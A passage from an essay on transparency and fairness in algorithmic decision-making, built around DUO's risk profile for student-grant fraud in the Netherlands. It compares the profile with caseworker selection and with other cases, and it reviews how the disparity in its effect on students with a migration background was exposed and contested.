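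Advice can shift responsibility to the person who receives it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed several fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. DUO could likewise have truthfully told a student that registering at an address further from their parents would have lowered their score. But this would have presented the student's address as the problem when the rule might be at fault.

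### Whether human deciders get an easier test

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often demand more openness from algorithms than from human decision-makers. People's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable. If a judge can satisfy the law by giving reasons, demanding the full workings of a model looks like a double standard.

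DUO's process allows a rare comparison between a formula and caseworkers, because both sorted the same students, with the formula going first. In 2014, among students who already had high-risk scores, caseworkers were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. The manual selection was more unequal than the formula and harder to examine. Algorithm Audit describes it as opaque because caseworkers followed no single protocol.

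The investigators found no sign that individual caseworkers were prejudiced. The instructions may explain much of the difference. They excluded student houses from visits and directed caseworkers towards students registered near their parents or with relatives. Distance from parents therefore counted in both the risk score and the selection for visits. Students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

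Human review is therefore a weak answer to complaints about a biased model unless somebody checks the reviewers too. Britain's welfare department gave a similar answer when documents revealed disparities in its own fraud detection system. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quotes a spokesperson saying that the tool does not replace human judgement and that a caseworker always looks at all available information.

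The comparison supports equal scrutiny, but that could mean scrutinising the caseworkers more rather than the formula less. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one reason for a stricter standard, since a prejudiced caseworker affects the students on one list, while a bad factor in DUO's formula affected everyone who received the grant.

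### What exposed the two systems

Defenders of readable models can accept that a branch does not justify a decision and still value it, because other people can read the rule and object to a bad reason, as the doctor who noticed the asthma rule did.

In the Dutch case, publishing the criteria did not stop the practice, though people had plenty of time to object. DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about bias, but it worked largely from documents that DUO supplied and warns that it may not have seen everything. Amnesty International reports that lawyers and DUO's own staff did raise concerns and that DUO failed to investigate them properly.

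The readable formula may even have reassured people. After another Dutch scandal, over a childcare benefits risk model that used nationality, DUO checked whether its own profile discriminated directly. It correctly concluded that the profile did not, since the formula mentions no protected trait, but it does not seem to have examined indirect discrimination.

The problem came to light in 2023, when journalists asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. Of those 376 students, 367 had a migration background. Lawyers' clients are not a random sample, but the figure led the minister to suspend the profile and order an investigation. Data from the statistics office later confirmed the pattern.

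No student could have discovered this from their own file. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) points out that an explanation of one decision is no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable. The paper makes this point about simplified models of black boxes, but it also holds for an exact branch. Every student could receive a true explanation, such as that living near their parents had raised their score, without anyone seeing which students received most of the visits.

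Holstege and colleagues tested whether software could find the affected group without data on ethnicity. Their program divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. In one cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk score, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. That cluster contained many vocational students living near their parents, and the researchers estimate that 41% of its members had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two. For a formula as simple as DUO's, the clusters add little, because the weights already show that vocational students living near their parents would score highly. The weights don't show those students' ethnic backgrounds, and that information came from the statistics office.

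Readability did help once investigators had the data. They could compare each of the three criteria with students' backgrounds, and found that education and distance had caused the disparity while age had reduced it. They could also separate the formula's effect from the caseworkers'. With a large ensemble, they would have had to run many experiments to learn as much.

Rotterdam's model of 500 trees drew criticism even though nobody could read it. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that some of the data could lead to biased results, and the city stopped using the model that year. A list of the inputs was enough to question the use of sex or language skills. The journalists measured the effect of those inputs by running the model.

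Contesting DUO's rule also took far longer than contesting a single fact. More than 6,000 students objected to DUO's findings, and about one in five succeeded. Courts heard nearly 1,500 cases, and students won a quarter of them. Amnesty International found no sign that any court had actively examined the risk profile for discrimination before October 2024. That month, a district court annulled a decision because DUO had selected the student using a discriminatory profile.
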